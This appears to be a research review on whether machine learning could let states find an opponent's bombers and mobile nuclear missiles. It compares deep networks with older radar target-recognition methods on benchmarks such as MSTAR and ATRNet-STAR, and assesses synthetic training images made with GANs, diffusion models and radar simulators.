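Darkness and cloud used to make the first step very hard. Optical satellites can see the ground for about 30% of all hours on average. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of hourly weather at two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that all four were visible at once in only 64 of 8,760 hours, or 0.7%. (If each base were visible 30% of the time, independently of the others, the figure would be 0.3⁴, or 0.8%.)

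Radar satellites avoid this problem, and their price is falling. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that designing and building a system of 21 military radar satellites would cost $33–46 billion. The Finnish company ICEYE has since built small ones for $5–10 million each. These cover much less ground, but a thousand of them would cost $5–10 billion to build. Fetter and Sankaran think hundreds or thousands could watch the Earth's surface persistently. A country that relies on bad weather to hide its bombers will probably lose that protection.

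Identification is a more lasting obstacle. Fetter and Sankaran describe a US Air Force program trained on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle. In a test that involved no attempt at deception, testers gave it data from a sensor looking almost straight down at several missiles. The program was right 25% of the time but reported a 90% success rate.

An opponent would try to keep its weapons from being recognised. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile nuclear missile whose launcher looked like a common articulated lorry. Even with the sharpest satellite images, analysts could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of others on Soviet roads. An air force can't easily disguise an existing bomber this way, but it can build shelters and decoys or add radar-absorbing material.

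It can also keep its best tricks for wartime, so that the attacker has no chance to train on them. Software can fail even when nobody planned the surprise. In the 1991 Gulf War, incoming missiles broke up in flight, and the debris confused the American Patriot defence system. Engineers needed eleven software modifications to make Patriot work against these missiles, and in a nuclear war they would not have time to make even one.

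Rare targets create a further difficulty. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that software which mistook only 0.01% of other vehicles for mobile launchers could still produce about 100 false targets for every real one. If it found every launcher, that ratio would require a million other vehicles per launcher:

1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100

The problem is smaller for aircraft. With a thousand civilian aircraft for every bomber, the same error rate would produce only one false target for every ten real bombers. An attacker could accept that when striking aircraft on the ground, although each false target might be an airliner.

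Finally, the attacker has to hit what it has found. Long-range ballistic missiles take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive, and a bomber whose crew is ready can leave in that time. American nuclear missiles can't receive target updates after launch, because officials feared an opponent might interfere with the updates. The attacker could fire at every place a target might have reached, but that would take up to a dozen warheads for one launcher confined to a single road, and several dozen if the launcher could use more roads. Aircraft or drones already close to the airfield would avoid the delay, if they could get through the air defences.

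Fetter and Sankaran conclude that "technologically mature and determined adversaries can offset any vulnerabilities to their nuclear forces" that machine learning creates. They expect "mixed effects" from the full set of technologies they examine, which includes satellites and cyberattack. They warn that several of these together could make bombers and mobile missiles vulnerable, and they are unsure whether governments will consider disguise and concealment enough or will also build more nuclear weapons. Their argument that the effect will be limited is therefore stronger for the survival of nuclear forces than for the arms race.

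This view depends on the bombers' owner being able to change their disguises faster than the attacker can retrain its software. A classifier that kept finding dispersed bombers while their owner used every available countermeasure would be strong evidence against it. Neither side is likely to see such a test, because the owner has good reason not to rehearse all its countermeasures where the attacker can watch.

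### Why the effect may differ between states

Horowitz, in a *Texas National Security Review* roundtable, finds logical arguments on both sides and no empirical evidence to settle the question. He thinks the answer depends first on how closely people's trust in the software matches its quality. People often trust a new technology too much. After it fails, they may trust it too little, even as it improves, and with experience their expectations become more accurate. An air-defence crew could therefore shoot at an airliner because it believed a wrong label or, after earlier failures, because it ignored a correct one.

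The other factor is how confident a state is in its retaliatory forces. Horowitz expects confident states to avoid risky uses of AI in their nuclear systems, and vulnerable ones to be more tempted by automation. If he is right, the danger lies mainly in the states with the smaller arsenals that Chernavskikh and Palayer consider most exposed. Such a state would be less secure if a rival's recognition software improved, and might then automate its own warning and response.

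Russia may count against this prediction, as a state with secure forces that is automating its nuclear systems anyway. It has one of the world's largest nuclear arsenals and is reportedly developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater vehicle that would operate autonomously. Horowitz calls Russia "a large caveat" and suggests that it relies on nuclear weapons because it believes its conventional forces are weaker than those of the United States. That is plausible, but it means that confidence in retaliatory forces doesn't by itself explain whether a state automates.

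### One classifier with opposite effects

Most of these claims are compatible because they concern different uses of the software. In air defence, a state identifies approaching aircraft. In a counterforce attack, one aimed at an opponent's nuclear forces, it looks for aircraft on the opponent's airfields. The same classifier, or at least the same methods, might reduce false alarms in air defence and also make the opponent fear a counterforce attack on its bombers.

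A simple decision rule shows how the two effects interact. Let p be the probability that an apparent attack is real, F the harm from retaliating when it is not, and W the harm from waiting when it is. A leader who wants to minimise the expected harm retaliates only if pW is greater than (1 − p)F, which means

p > F / (F + W)

If F is 9 and W is 1, the leader needs to be more than 90% sure. Now suppose the opponent learns to find dispersed bombers, so that the leader could lose most of the retaliatory force by waiting, and W rises to 3. The threshold falls to 75%. A leader who thinks a warning is 80% likely to be real would have waited before, but would now retaliate.

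Better recognition in the leader's own air defences changes p instead. An airliner that once looked 80% likely to be part of an attack might look only 5% likely, and the leader would wait under either threshold. Shelters and decoys would bring W down again. Real leaders don't calculate like this, and the numbers are invented, but the rule helps show which variable each side in the debate is discussing. Messmer's hope concerns p, the fear of a disarming strike concerns W, and Fetter and Sankaran expect the owner to limit how far W rises.

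A government can test how accurately its own air defences identify aircraft, but it has to guess how well a rival could find its bombers, and in a crisis it may well assume the worst.

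## Do deep networks recognise targets better than older methods?

Boulanin gave no figure for the claim that deep learning would perform much better than traditional methods in ATR. Engineers have measured the difference many times, mostly on radar images of parked army vehicles. On these images, deep networks score only about one to four percentage points higher than the best older methods. The networks' accuracy also drops steeply when the site or viewing angle changes. The largest recent benchmark includes no older methods, so it does not show whether the networks' accuracy drops less than theirs.

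### The images behind most of the claims

Most of the evidence comes from MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a set of SAR images that the US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA released in the 1990s. More than half of SAR recognition studies still use it, according to *ATRNet-STAR*. The standard version has ten target types: two tanks, four lighter armoured vehicles, a self-propelled howitzer, an anti-aircraft gun, a lorry and a bulldozer. The radar could separate details about 0.3 metres apart, which gives about 23 resolution intervals along the seven-metre hull of a T-72 tank.

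In the usual test, researchers train a classifier on images from a radar looking down at 17° below the horizontal and test it on images from 15°. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, counts 3,671 training images and 3,203 test images. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf list 14 individual vehicles of ten types, and the most common version of the test uses the same 14 for training and testing. Most of the public images also come from one grassy site. A high score therefore shows that a classifier can recognise particular vehicles at a familiar site from almost the same angle. This is weak evidence that it could recognise parked aircraft, and even weaker evidence that it could recognise aircraft in flight.

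### A lead of a few points

Deep learning looked far better in early comparisons. *A Multiple Radar Approach for Automatic Target Recognition of Aircraft* (2017) collects several MSTAR results. Template matching by mean squared error scored 77.4% on ten types. A support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest margin between types, scored 90.7%. Deep networks scored between 99.0% and 99.5%.

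The support vector machine was not the strongest older method, however. *SAR ATR under Limited Training Data Via MobileNetV3* (2023) lists accuracy for several methods as the training set grows:

| Method | Smallest training set | Largest training set |
|---|---|---|
| Boosting (AdaBoost) | 75.7% | 93.5% |
| Support vector machine on compressed images | 76.4% | 94.3% |
| Sparse representation (LC-KSVD) | 78.8% | 95.1% |
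| Deep network combined with a GAN | 84.4% | 97.5% |

Boosting combines many weak classifiers and gives extra weight to the images that earlier ones got wrong. Sparse representation tries to rebuild a new image from a few stored patterns, then chooses the type whose patterns rebuild it best. With the largest training set, the network beat sparse representation by 2.4 points and made about half as many errors. With the smallest set, it led by 5.6 points, and this result matters more for equipment that analysts rarely see.

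Not every network performs well with few training images. MobileNetV3, named in the paper's title, scored 85.5% with 20 images per type but only 47.6% with ten.

Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf compared dozens of published methods. When the test included several versions of the T-72 and of the BMP-2, an infantry fighting vehicle, deep networks scored about four points higher than sparse representation. With a single version of each, the gap was 0.7 points. One method with hand-designed features also ranked among the leaders. The researchers attribute the networks' advantage to fine detail, which sparse methods lose when they shrink the images.

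Results for statistical models are similar. *Discriminative models for robust image classification* (2016) tested a support vector machine, boosting, a model that describes each target type's radar returns with bell-shaped distributions, and a new graphical model that records which image features vary together. The graphical model performed best overall, especially with few training images, but the gap between the methods began to narrow as the training sets grew.

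Small differences between papers' results deserve little weight. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf found more than 17 versions of the standard test and more than 33 of the harder ones. Researchers also know the test images in advance and can adjust their methods to suit them. Most leave out the decoy object that comes with MSTAR, so they don't test whether the classifier can label an object as unknown.

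### Recognising vehicles by the grass

A classifier can also do well on MSTAR without using the part of the image that shows the vehicle. Schumacher and colleagues showed in 2004 and 2005 that several methods scored highly partly because the training and test images shared the same background clutter. Deep networks became common in the field only years later, so the flaw has inflated the scores of older methods too.

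Shaya measured the effect with ConvNeXt, a modern network pretrained on photographs, and averaged every result over three training runs. Each image is 128 pixels square, with the vehicle in the middle. Shaya blacked out the central 96 by 96 pixels in both training and testing, leaving only a 16-pixel border of ground. The network still identified the correct vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 99.1% with the whole image and 10% for guessing.

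In a 2018 study summarised by Shaya, Heiligers and Huizing removed everything except the vehicle from the images and still got 97.2% accuracy, so the background isn't needed for accurate recognition. But a network trained on whole images can learn from both vehicle and background, and the usual score doesn't measure how much it relies on each. When Belloni and colleagues trained a network on whole images and removed the background only during testing, accuracy fell from 98% to 33%. When they hid the vehicle instead, it fell to 27%. Part of the drop probably came from testing the network on a kind of image it hadn't seen in training.

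Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, divided the credit more carefully. They split each image into the vehicle (T), its radar shadow (S) and the surrounding clutter (C). They then calculated the Shapley value of each region, a method from game theory for sharing out the result of joint work. For the clutter it is

φ(C) = ⅓[v(C) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(C,T) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(C,S) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(C,T,S) − v(T,S)]

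where v is the network's score for the correct type when it can see only the regions in brackets and noise replaces the rest. Each difference measures how much the clutter adds to whatever the network could already see.

Across eight networks, the share of the classification attributed to clutter ranged from 27% to 50%. The network that relied most on clutter, a small ConvNeXt, also had the highest test accuracy on MSTAR, at 98.2%.

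Li and colleagues traced part of the problem to brightness. The ratio between a vehicle's brightness and that of the surrounding clutter can depend on factors such as the height and moisture of the vegetation. This ratio varies between vehicle types, but for each type it is nearly the same in training and testing. When they randomly rescaled the clutter's brightness, networks relied on the clutter less, but the larger ones still used its texture.

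### A new angle or a different version of the vehicle

In harder MSTAR tests, the vehicle or the angle differs from the training data. In one of them, researchers train on a single version of the BMP-2 and test on others. Most of the methods that Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf compared on this test used sparse representation, but a deep network scored highest.

Older methods remained accurate after a modest change in depression angle, the angle at which the radar looks down. In a test with three vehicles, the methods that Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf compared averaged 98.2% at 30°, and again most of them used sparse representation. At 45° the average dropped to 76.3%. The best result at that angle, 91.7%, came from a sparse-representation method, and Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf concluded that such methods were more robust to changed conditions. But their comparison of angles included almost no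 deep networks, so it doesn't show that networks would have done worse.

### What the US Air Force disclosed in 2021

The US Air Force program that Fetter and Sankaran cite became public in December 2021. It was right about 25% of the time on data from a new sensor but reported a 90% success rate. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported that Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, called the experimental program "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

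Simpson did not name the program or its developer. The article does not give the type of sensor or algorithm, the number of test images, the score before the change or how the program expressed its confidence. The 25% figure is approximate. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles changed at the same time, so outsiders can't tell which caused the failure. Simpson also did not compare the program with an older method. The account is good evidence that one military classifier failed badly outside its training conditions while its confidence stayed high, which is a calibration problem, but it can't show how common such failures are.

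Later retellings make this result sound more like a combat failure. Military Times writes that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", but the original article describes a test with data from a different sensor. Military Times also cites Pentagon figures, which Bloomberg published in 2024, on Maven, the US military's software for finding objects in imagery. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Those figures are old for a system in active development, but they show how far a fielded system could fall short of laboratory scores.

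### Forty vehicles at five sites

China's National University of Defense Technology released the ATRNet-STAR dataset in 2025 to replace MSTAR. A radar carried by a drone imaged 40 models of civilian vehicle at five sites, at four depression angles and in two frequency bands. Shaya points out that the published total of 194,324 counts each image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems. Shaya found 97,375 images in the version projected onto the ground.

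*ATRNet-STAR* reports how ten networks performed when one condition changed between training and testing. The table gives accuracy for ConvNeXt, for SARATR-X, a network that the same laboratory pretrained on radar images, and for whichever of the ten did best:

| What changed | ConvNeXt | SARATR-X | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (images divided at random) | 96.0% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Frequency band | 88.4% | 89.2% | 89.2% |
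| Polarisation | 83.1% | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| Depression angle, from 15° to 30–60° | 43.1% | 39.9% | 43.1% |
| Vehicle heading, from 0–60° to the rest | 21.1% | 26.4% | 29.0% |
| Site, from open ground to cluttered places | 16.5% | 19.5% | 33.6% |

Guessing would score 2.5%, so even the lowest score in the table is well above chance, but it is too low for a commander to use. The networks still worked fairly well in a new frequency band. But the same drone carried both antennas and the resolution stayed the same, so a completely different radar could lower their scores more.

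The top score is also easier to reach than it looks, because images of one vehicle from neighbouring headings are nearly identical, and a random split puts some in the training set and others in the test set.

All ten classifiers are neural networks, so the table doesn't show whether deep learning still outperforms older methods. The results suggest that some older ideas are still useful. A network that also used scattering centres, which radar engineers had long used as hand-designed features, scored 26.3% in woodland, compared with 4.2% for ConvNeXt. The best network on unfamiliar sites learned to outline the vehicle as well as identify it.

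### How much of the loss comes from the background

Shaya ran the blackout experiment on these images too. From the background alone, the network identified the vehicle 75.6% of the time at sites in its training data, but only 6.9% of the time at new sites. Blacking out the background raised accuracy at new sites from 22.8% to 30.8%, so the background had been causing some of the errors there.

Most of the loss remained, however, since the same treatment gave 94.7% at the familiar sites. The background may account for some of this loss. Shaya kept a square of 80 by 80 pixels around each vehicle, but a typical vehicle fits in a box of 45 by 45, so about two-thirds of the visible area was background. Trees and buildings also change the vehicle's own echo by hiding parts of it or adding reflections.

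A classifier can keep its accuracy in unfamiliar surroundings. Chern and colleagues trained their Lockheed Martin system on gas wells in Pennsylvania, New Mexico, Canada and Russia, then tested it on satellite images of North Dakota. It found 90% of the wells, the same share as in the regions it had trained on, and its precision was also unchanged. The test contained only 44 wells, and finding a large object in an optical image is easier than telling 40 vehicles apart by radar. But the result suggests that training on widely varied landscapes helps, whereas classifiers in the ATRNet-STAR site test could train only on sandstone and bare soil.

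### Gaps in the library

To test changes in depression angle, Shaya kept the number of training images fixed at 230 per vehicle. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° from the test angle, 39% when it was 30° away, and 26% when it was 45° away. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help, although it might with a larger collection.

Shaya also tested an incomplete library, which is probably what an intelligence service has. Thirty of the 40 vehicles had training images at the test angle, while the other ten had images only from an angle 45° away. The network recognised those ten 9.0% of the time. Its accuracy had been higher, at 22.4%, when none of the 40 had images at the test angle. It labelled 89.5% of the images of the ten as one of the other thirty, compared with the 75% expected from uniform guessing. Shaya's explanation is that the network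 had learned to associate the look of the test angle with the thirty vehicles it was trained on at that angle.

If the same holds for aircraft, the software would often mistake a rarely photographed bomber at an unfamiliar angle for a well-documented airliner. Because the angle of each new image is known, Shaya proposes that the software compare it with the closest angle in each candidate's training images and pass the case to an analyst if the gap is large.

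### Pretrained radar models and vision-language models

Researchers hope a network will learn more robust features if it first trains on many unlabelled radar images. *SARATR-X* (2024) describes a model pretrained on about 180,000 such images of vehicles, ships, aircraft and other targets. During pretraining, the model learns to fill in hidden parts of each image. It then learns the names of the targets from a smaller labelled set.

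Pretraining on radar images helped much more under familiar conditions than on new sites. In the ATRNet-STAR tests, the pretrained network, SARATR-X, scored 96.4% on the random split, against 86.8% for a network with the same architecture but without the radar pretraining. On new sites, the pretraining raised the score from 15.8% to 19.5%.

Shaya found that SARATR-X relied on the background even more than ConvNeXt. With the vehicle blacked out, SARATR-X scored 79.2% on MSTAR, about six points more than ConvNeXt, although the two networks tied on whole images. Shaya suspects that filling in hidden patches teaches a network a lot about terrain texture, but has not tested this. On new sites, SARATR-X did worse than ConvNeXt in Shaya's experiments but better in the official experiments, so which network does better probably depends on details of the training.

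Vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, have not yet overtaken specialised networks on MSTAR. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) trained one on the MSTAR images and tested five saved versions from a single training run. They averaged 95.8%, and the best reached 98.2%. The paper warns that a version chosen for its test score may not do as well on new data. Shaya also tried CLIP, a general model that links photographs with captions, and SARCLIP, a version for radar. Without further training of the models themselves, both fell well below specialised networks on MSTAR. A stronger general model might do better, but its results would be open to the same doubts about background and angle.

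### A test that would settle the question

The ATRNet-STAR tests change one condition at a time. An air force trying to recognise foreign equipment may face a new site, a different sensor and an unfamiliar version of the target at once, as the Air Force's program partly did in 2021.

In a decisive test, deep networks and the strongest older methods, including sparse representation, would train on the same images. The organisers would then test them at a new site, with a new radar and on new versions of the targets, changing each condition separately before combining all three. They would also include target types that no classifier had seen, which should be labelled "unknown". Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf have already proposed keeping the test labels secret so that researchers cannot tune their methods to them. Blacking out only the vehicle, and then only the background, would show which one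 each classifier had used.

If networks kept a lead of several points when all the test conditions changed, the result would support Boulanin's expectation. Their lead on MSTAR would seem to be specific to that collection of images if the older methods caught up. For aircraft in flight, the organisers would also have to keep whole flights out of the training data, because two radar profiles recorded a moment apart can be nearly identical.

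## Can synthetic images train a classifier that works on real ones?

Nearly all the classifiers in those comparisons were trained on measured images, but a government may not have any of a rival's newest bomber. Engineers have therefore also trained classifiers on synthetic images alone and tested them on measured ones. On radar images of army vehicles, the accuracy of these classifiers has ranged from under 25% to about 95%, depending mostly on how closely the simulated vehicles match the real ones and how much the developers vary the simulated images. Engineers call the accuracy lost between synthetic and measured data the synthetic-to-real gap. Most of the progress in narrowing it has come from physics simulators and three-dimensional models, while GANs have mainly helped to make simulated images look as if a real sensor had recorded them.

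### How a GAN learns

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police trying to spot the fake money. Training adjusts the discriminator D to raise the quantity given earlier, V = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))], and the generator G to lower it. G can affect only the second term.

The software trains the two networks alternately. It adjusts D's weights slightly to better separate a batch of training images from a batch of generated ones, then generates a new batch and adjusts G's weights so that D rates the images as more likely to be real. G never receives a training image and learns only through D, whose output indicates how a small change to each pixel would make the image more convincing. Early on, D identifies the crude images as fake with near certainty, which leaves G with almost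 nothing to learn from. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore recommended training G to raise log D(G(z)) instead, which has the same end point but gives a stronger signal at the start.

The end point follows from a short calculation. Let p_data be how often a given image occurs in the training data and p_g how often the generator produces it. That image contributes p_data log D + p_g log(1 − D) to V, which is largest when

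D = p_data / (p_data + p_g)

If nose-on views make up 2% of the training images but 6% of the generated ones, the best discriminator gives such a view a 2/(2 + 6) = 25% chance of being real, and G learns to produce fewer of them. Putting the best D back into V leaves

V = −log 4 + 2 · JSD(p_data, p_g)

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much two distributions differ. It is zero only when they are identical. The best possible generator therefore reproduces the distribution of its training data exactly, and D can only answer ½ for every image. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) adds that the guarantee of reaching this point assumes that training can adjust the two functions directly, whereas in practice it adjusts the weights of networks.

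In the formula for D, p_data is zero for any view missing from the training data, so the best discriminator gives an image of that view no chance of being real, even if it is physically perfect. A GAN trained only on overhead photographs of a bomber would therefore be penalised for producing a correct picture of it from below. Real discriminators are imperfect and may accept some images of unfamiliar views, but nothing in the objective makes those images accurate.

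A generator can also produce less variety than its training data contains. If it trains too long without an update to the discriminator, it may turn most random inputs into a few images that the discriminator accepts as real. Goodfellow and colleagues called this "the Helvetica scenario", and engineers now call it mode collapse. In ATR, it could produce a thousand synthetic images of bombers, all seen from nearly the same angle.

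### Choosing the type and the viewing angle

The user of a basic GAN cannot control what it generates. *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) introduced a version that supplies a label to both the generator and the discriminator. The generator has to produce an image that fits the label, and the discriminator evaluates the image and label together. For ATR, the label can be the target's type, its heading or both.

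Wang, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *SAR Target Image Generation Method Using Azimuth-Controllable Generative Adversarial Network*, controlled the heading in another way. Their generator takes two measured radar images of a vehicle at neighbouring headings and produces one from in between. A discriminator checks whether the result looks real, and a further network estimates its heading. They then trained a classifier on MSTAR with and without the generated images:

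| Gap between measured headings | Measured images | Accuracy without generated images | Accuracy with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 550 | 96.2% | 98.2% |
| 10° | 308 | 95.1% | 97.7% |
| 15° | 214 | 93.9% | 97.1% |
| 20° | 167 | 92.5% | 96.4% |

The generated images helped most when measured ones were scarce, but they were also least accurate then. With a 20° gap between measured images, adding generated ones removed about half of the classifier's errors. Their headings were still off by 7.3°, even though the midpoint of that gap is only 10° from either measured image. At a gap of 30°, the generated images no longer resembled the real ones.

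Part of the gain may have come from generated images that closely copied measured ones. During training, the discriminator compared each generated image with a real one from near the midpoint, so the GAN needed examples of the headings it was learning to fill in. The experiment also used the standard MSTAR test, in which conditions differ little from those in training. It is good evidence that a GAN can fill small gaps in a collection that already covers the target from all sides, but it provides no evidence that a GAN can supply a side that nobody has measured.

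### Simulators and rendering engines

A simulator can supply a side of the target missing from the real images because it works from a three-dimensional model. The model is made of many small flat facets, and the simulator's developers assign each one a material. They also specify the radar's frequency, resolution and noise. The software then calculates the echo from any direction they choose and labels the image automatically.

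The most exact programs solve the equations of electromagnetism for the whole object, which takes too long for the thousands of images a network needs. Faster programs treat radar waves as rays that bounce off surfaces. Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025), in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, compared two of them, both from the French company Scalian DS:

- MOCEM, which the company has developed for the French defence ministry for more than 20 years, searches the model for shapes known to dominate a radar echo, such as flat plates and corners formed by two or three plates. It calculates the contribution of each with a formula.
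- Salsa, which is newer, fires a dense grid of rays at the model, follows each through as many as five bounces and adds up what returns. It has no list of shapes to look for.

Both programs simplify the physics and depend on the quality of the three-dimensional model, but they can produce a lot of data with little computing power. For an earlier experiment, two ordinary personal computers running MOCEM took two weeks to produce 21,600 images, covering each of ten vehicles at 720 headings and three depression angles.

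Rendering engines, often made for video games, do the equivalent job for optical images. They place model aircraft on a model airfield and calculate how sunlight, shadows and weather would make them look to a camera overhead. Both kinds of software need the aircraft's shape, but a radar simulator also needs data on how the surfaces reflect radio waves.

Generative models don't contain this physics unless someone adds it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues write in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Synthetic Aperture Radar* (2024) that most of these models don't incorporate knowledge of radar, which makes it hard to produce varied images with the right physical properties. Two pictures that look equally convincing to a person may differ in the bright points a classifier relies on.

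### Diffusion models and the aircraft results of 2026

The articles on nuclear strategy named GANs because GANs were the leading image generators when Boulanin wrote in 2019. Much of the recent research on generating radar images uses diffusion models instead. During training, the software adds random noise to real images and a network learns to remove it in small steps. To make a new image, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in the same way, usually guided by text or a label. Most of the generators described in Zhou and colleagues' 2025 survey are diffusion models. According to *A Task-Driven and Quality-Assured Agent Framework for SAR Data Generation* (2026), GANs may suffer mode collapse, diffusion models are expressive but need a lot of computing, and simulation is interpretable but often leaves a synthetic-to-real gap.

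Diffusion models have also made it easier to imitate a new sensor. According to *Cross-Sensor SAR Data Generation Using Diffusion Models and Feature Migration* (2026), earlier GANs could produce an image in the style of a second radar only by converting an existing image from the first. Its method generates the content from a text description, then adds the second radar's style, which it learns from a few images. But like GANs, diffusion models learn to imitate their training data, so they can't infer the shape of an unfamiliar aircraft.

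*PriSAR* (2026), the newest work on aircraft, addresses this with a diffusion model guided by three-dimensional geometry. Its developers collected 8,536 radar images of four light aircraft, including the Cessna 208 and the Pilatus PC-12, at an airport in Shanxi, China. They trained the generator on 1,870 of these, spaced 10° apart in heading, and kept other real images to combine with the generated ones when training a classifier. The generator therefore had views of every aircraft from all around, much more than an intelligence service might have of a new bomber.

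*GeoDiff-SAR II* (2026) describes a similar approach, used to train a classifier to name the heading of a target in a radar image. The real training images covered only a few directions. The classifier's F1 score was 2.5% when it trained on those images alone and 95.0% when the researchers added generated views. F1 combines the share of a classifier's answers that are correct with the share of targets it finds. The low first score is unsurprising, because a classifier can hardly learn to name headings for which it has no examples. The result shows that a generator guided by a three-dimensional model can fill in missing directions well enough for a classifier to tell them apart, but recognising an aircraft's heading is a different task from recognising its type.

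### Making simulated images look measured

A GAN can also start from a simulated image instead of random numbers. The generator, then called a refiner, alters the image until the discriminator can't distinguish it from measured images. The simulator provides the target, and the GAN adds effects that the simulator left out.

Researchers turned to synthetic images partly because military examples were scarce. *Domain Adaptive Generation of Aircraft on Satellite Imagery* (2018) points out that military aircraft may fly rarely or stay hidden in shelters. It describes pasting pictures of aircraft onto satellite images, then using a refiner to make them blend in.

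Many later projects used CycleGAN, which doesn't need matching pairs of simulated and real images. One generator makes simulated images look real, another makes real images look simulated, and each has its own discriminator. Training also requires that an image sent through both generators comes back nearly unchanged, which discourages them from replacing the aircraft with something else. Liu, Liu and Luo (2020), in *Can Synthetic Data Improve Object Detection Results for Remote Sensing Images?*, used CycleGAN to make rendered aircraft images resemble unlabelled real ones. They still trained the detector on a small amount of labelled real data afterwards to raise its accuracy.

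On radar images of vehicles, two teams obtained almost 95% accuracy with GAN refiners, according to Camus and colleagues' review. An earlier refiner that was not a GAN reached only 55%. But all these refiners learned from measured images, and Camus and colleagues' own could not refine vehicle types it had not seen in training. This is a serious problem because developers most need synthetic data for the types they have no measurements of.

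### Ninety-five per cent on SAMPLE

The most encouraging result comes from SAMPLE, the collection that DSIAC describes, which pairs measured radar images of ten army vehicles with simulations of the same vehicles at the same angles. In 2021 Inkawhich and colleagues trained networks only on the simulated images and tested them on the measured ones. An ordinary network scored 64%. They raised the score to 91% by adding random noise to the training images, switching off random parts of the network during training and softening the labels to produce less confident predictions. Averaging the predictions of several networks raised it to about 95%.

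Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux showed in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) how much this success depended on the data. The creators of SAMPLE had used three-dimensional models of the actual vehicles that the radar imaged, and had adjusted them to match notes and photographs from the measurement campaign. They had also shifted each measured image so that the vehicle lined up with the one in the matching simulated image. A user could not align an image of an unknown vehicle this way, because choosing the matching simulated image requires knowing what the vehicle is. All the headings lay between 10° and 80°, which leaves out views from directly in front, behind and the side.

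Camus and colleagues then made the test slightly more realistic by undoing the shifts and adding measured images of other versions of the T-72 and the BMP-2. The training method that had scored 91% now scored 48%, and the best method reached 49%. Randomly shifting the training images raised the top score to 66%. Most of the three-dimensional models still matched the vehicles in the test, so a real adversary could make the task much harder.

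### Vehicles from the internet

To make their own training data, Camus and colleagues downloaded models of the ten MSTAR vehicles and ran MOCEM on them. They did not correct the models to match the real vehicles. The bulldozer was 30 cm too long and 25 cm too wide, and its blade was in the wrong position. The lorry was 40 cm too long and lacked a bumper and a winch. A log on the back of the anti-aircraft gun had been given the radar properties of metal.

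An ordinary network trained on these images recognised 24% of the measured vehicles, compared with 10% for guessing. Domain randomisation and adversarial training improved accuracy the most. In domain randomisation, the developers choose new random values for many of the simulator's settings each time they show the network an image. Here they varied the radar's resolution and noise, the brightness of the ground and the vehicle's position, and deleted some of the vehicle's brightest points. In adversarial training, the software changes every image slightly in the way that most increases the network's error, so the network learns not to depend on fragile details. Combining both techniques with a larger network and averaged predictions raised accuracy to 75%.

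Randomisation added 25 percentage points when the developers had guessed the brightness of the ground badly, and 7 when they had guessed it correctly. This partly answers the objection by Browne and colleagues that a simulation includes only known variables. Developers don't need to know the value of every variable if they can train across the plausible range, but they still need to know which variables to vary. Deleting bright points at random does, however, prepare a network for some changes that nobody has specifically modelled.

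The classifier averaged 75%, but it recognised 96% of the self-propelled howitzers and only 48% of the BRDM-2 scout cars. Camus and colleagues also noticed that even the methods that failed on measured images had appeared to train well, so developers without measured images would have had no warning of the failure.

One comparison suggests that varied simulations can be more useful for training than measured images of one particular tank. When the researchers trained an older kind of network on measured images of a single T-72, it recognised that tank 93% of the time but other T-72s only 72% of the time. Their own classifier, trained without any measured images, averaged 77% across the T-72s. The comparison covers only two vehicle types, and the networks and training methods also differed, so the synthetic images may not explain all of the difference.

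### Two simulators together

In a 2025 experiment, Camus, Houssay and colleagues tested how much the choice of simulator matters. They gave MOCEM and Salsa the same downloaded vehicle models with the same materials, and trained the same kind of network on the images from each. On measured MSTAR images, the classifiers trained on MOCEM images scored 80.6%, those trained on Salsa images scored 86.4%, and those trained on both scored 87.9%.

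Since everything else was the same, the gap of nearly six points came from how the programs find and calculate echoes. Both use the same approximate physics, so a more exact calculation might improve accuracy further. Combining the two programs removed about a tenth of the errors that remained with Salsa alone, presumably because their errors differ somewhat.

Many of the remaining errors were between similar vehicles. The classifier labelled 20% of the T-72 images as T-62s, another Soviet tank of similar size. Counting the two tanks as one class would raise accuracy to 92%. Camus and colleagues report similar results from a blind test, in which the developers never saw the test images. It used other targets, another radar and different viewing angles. They give no figures for this test, but it reduces the worry that, over years of work on MSTAR, they had learned to fit their method to its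 test images.

These scores involved no GANs and no measured training images of the targets, but the developers knew the MSTAR radar's characteristics and set the simulators to match. They suggest that measurements may be more useful for adjusting a simulator and checking the finished classifier than for training it.

It would be a mistake to rank the published results by accuracy alone:

| Training images | Headings in the test | Three-dimensional models | Accuracy on measured images |
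|---|---|---|---|
| SAMPLE simulations | 10° to 80° | Matched to the vehicles in the test | 91%, or about 95% with several networks |
| SAMPLE simulations, altered test | 10° to 80° | Some vehicles in the test differed | 49% |
| MOCEM, 2022 | Full circle | Downloaded, not matched | 75% |
| MOCEM, 2025 | Full circle | Downloaded, not matched | 81% |
| Salsa, 2025 | Full circle | Downloaded, not matched | 86% |
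| MOCEM and Salsa, 2025 | Full circle | Downloaded, not matched | 88% |

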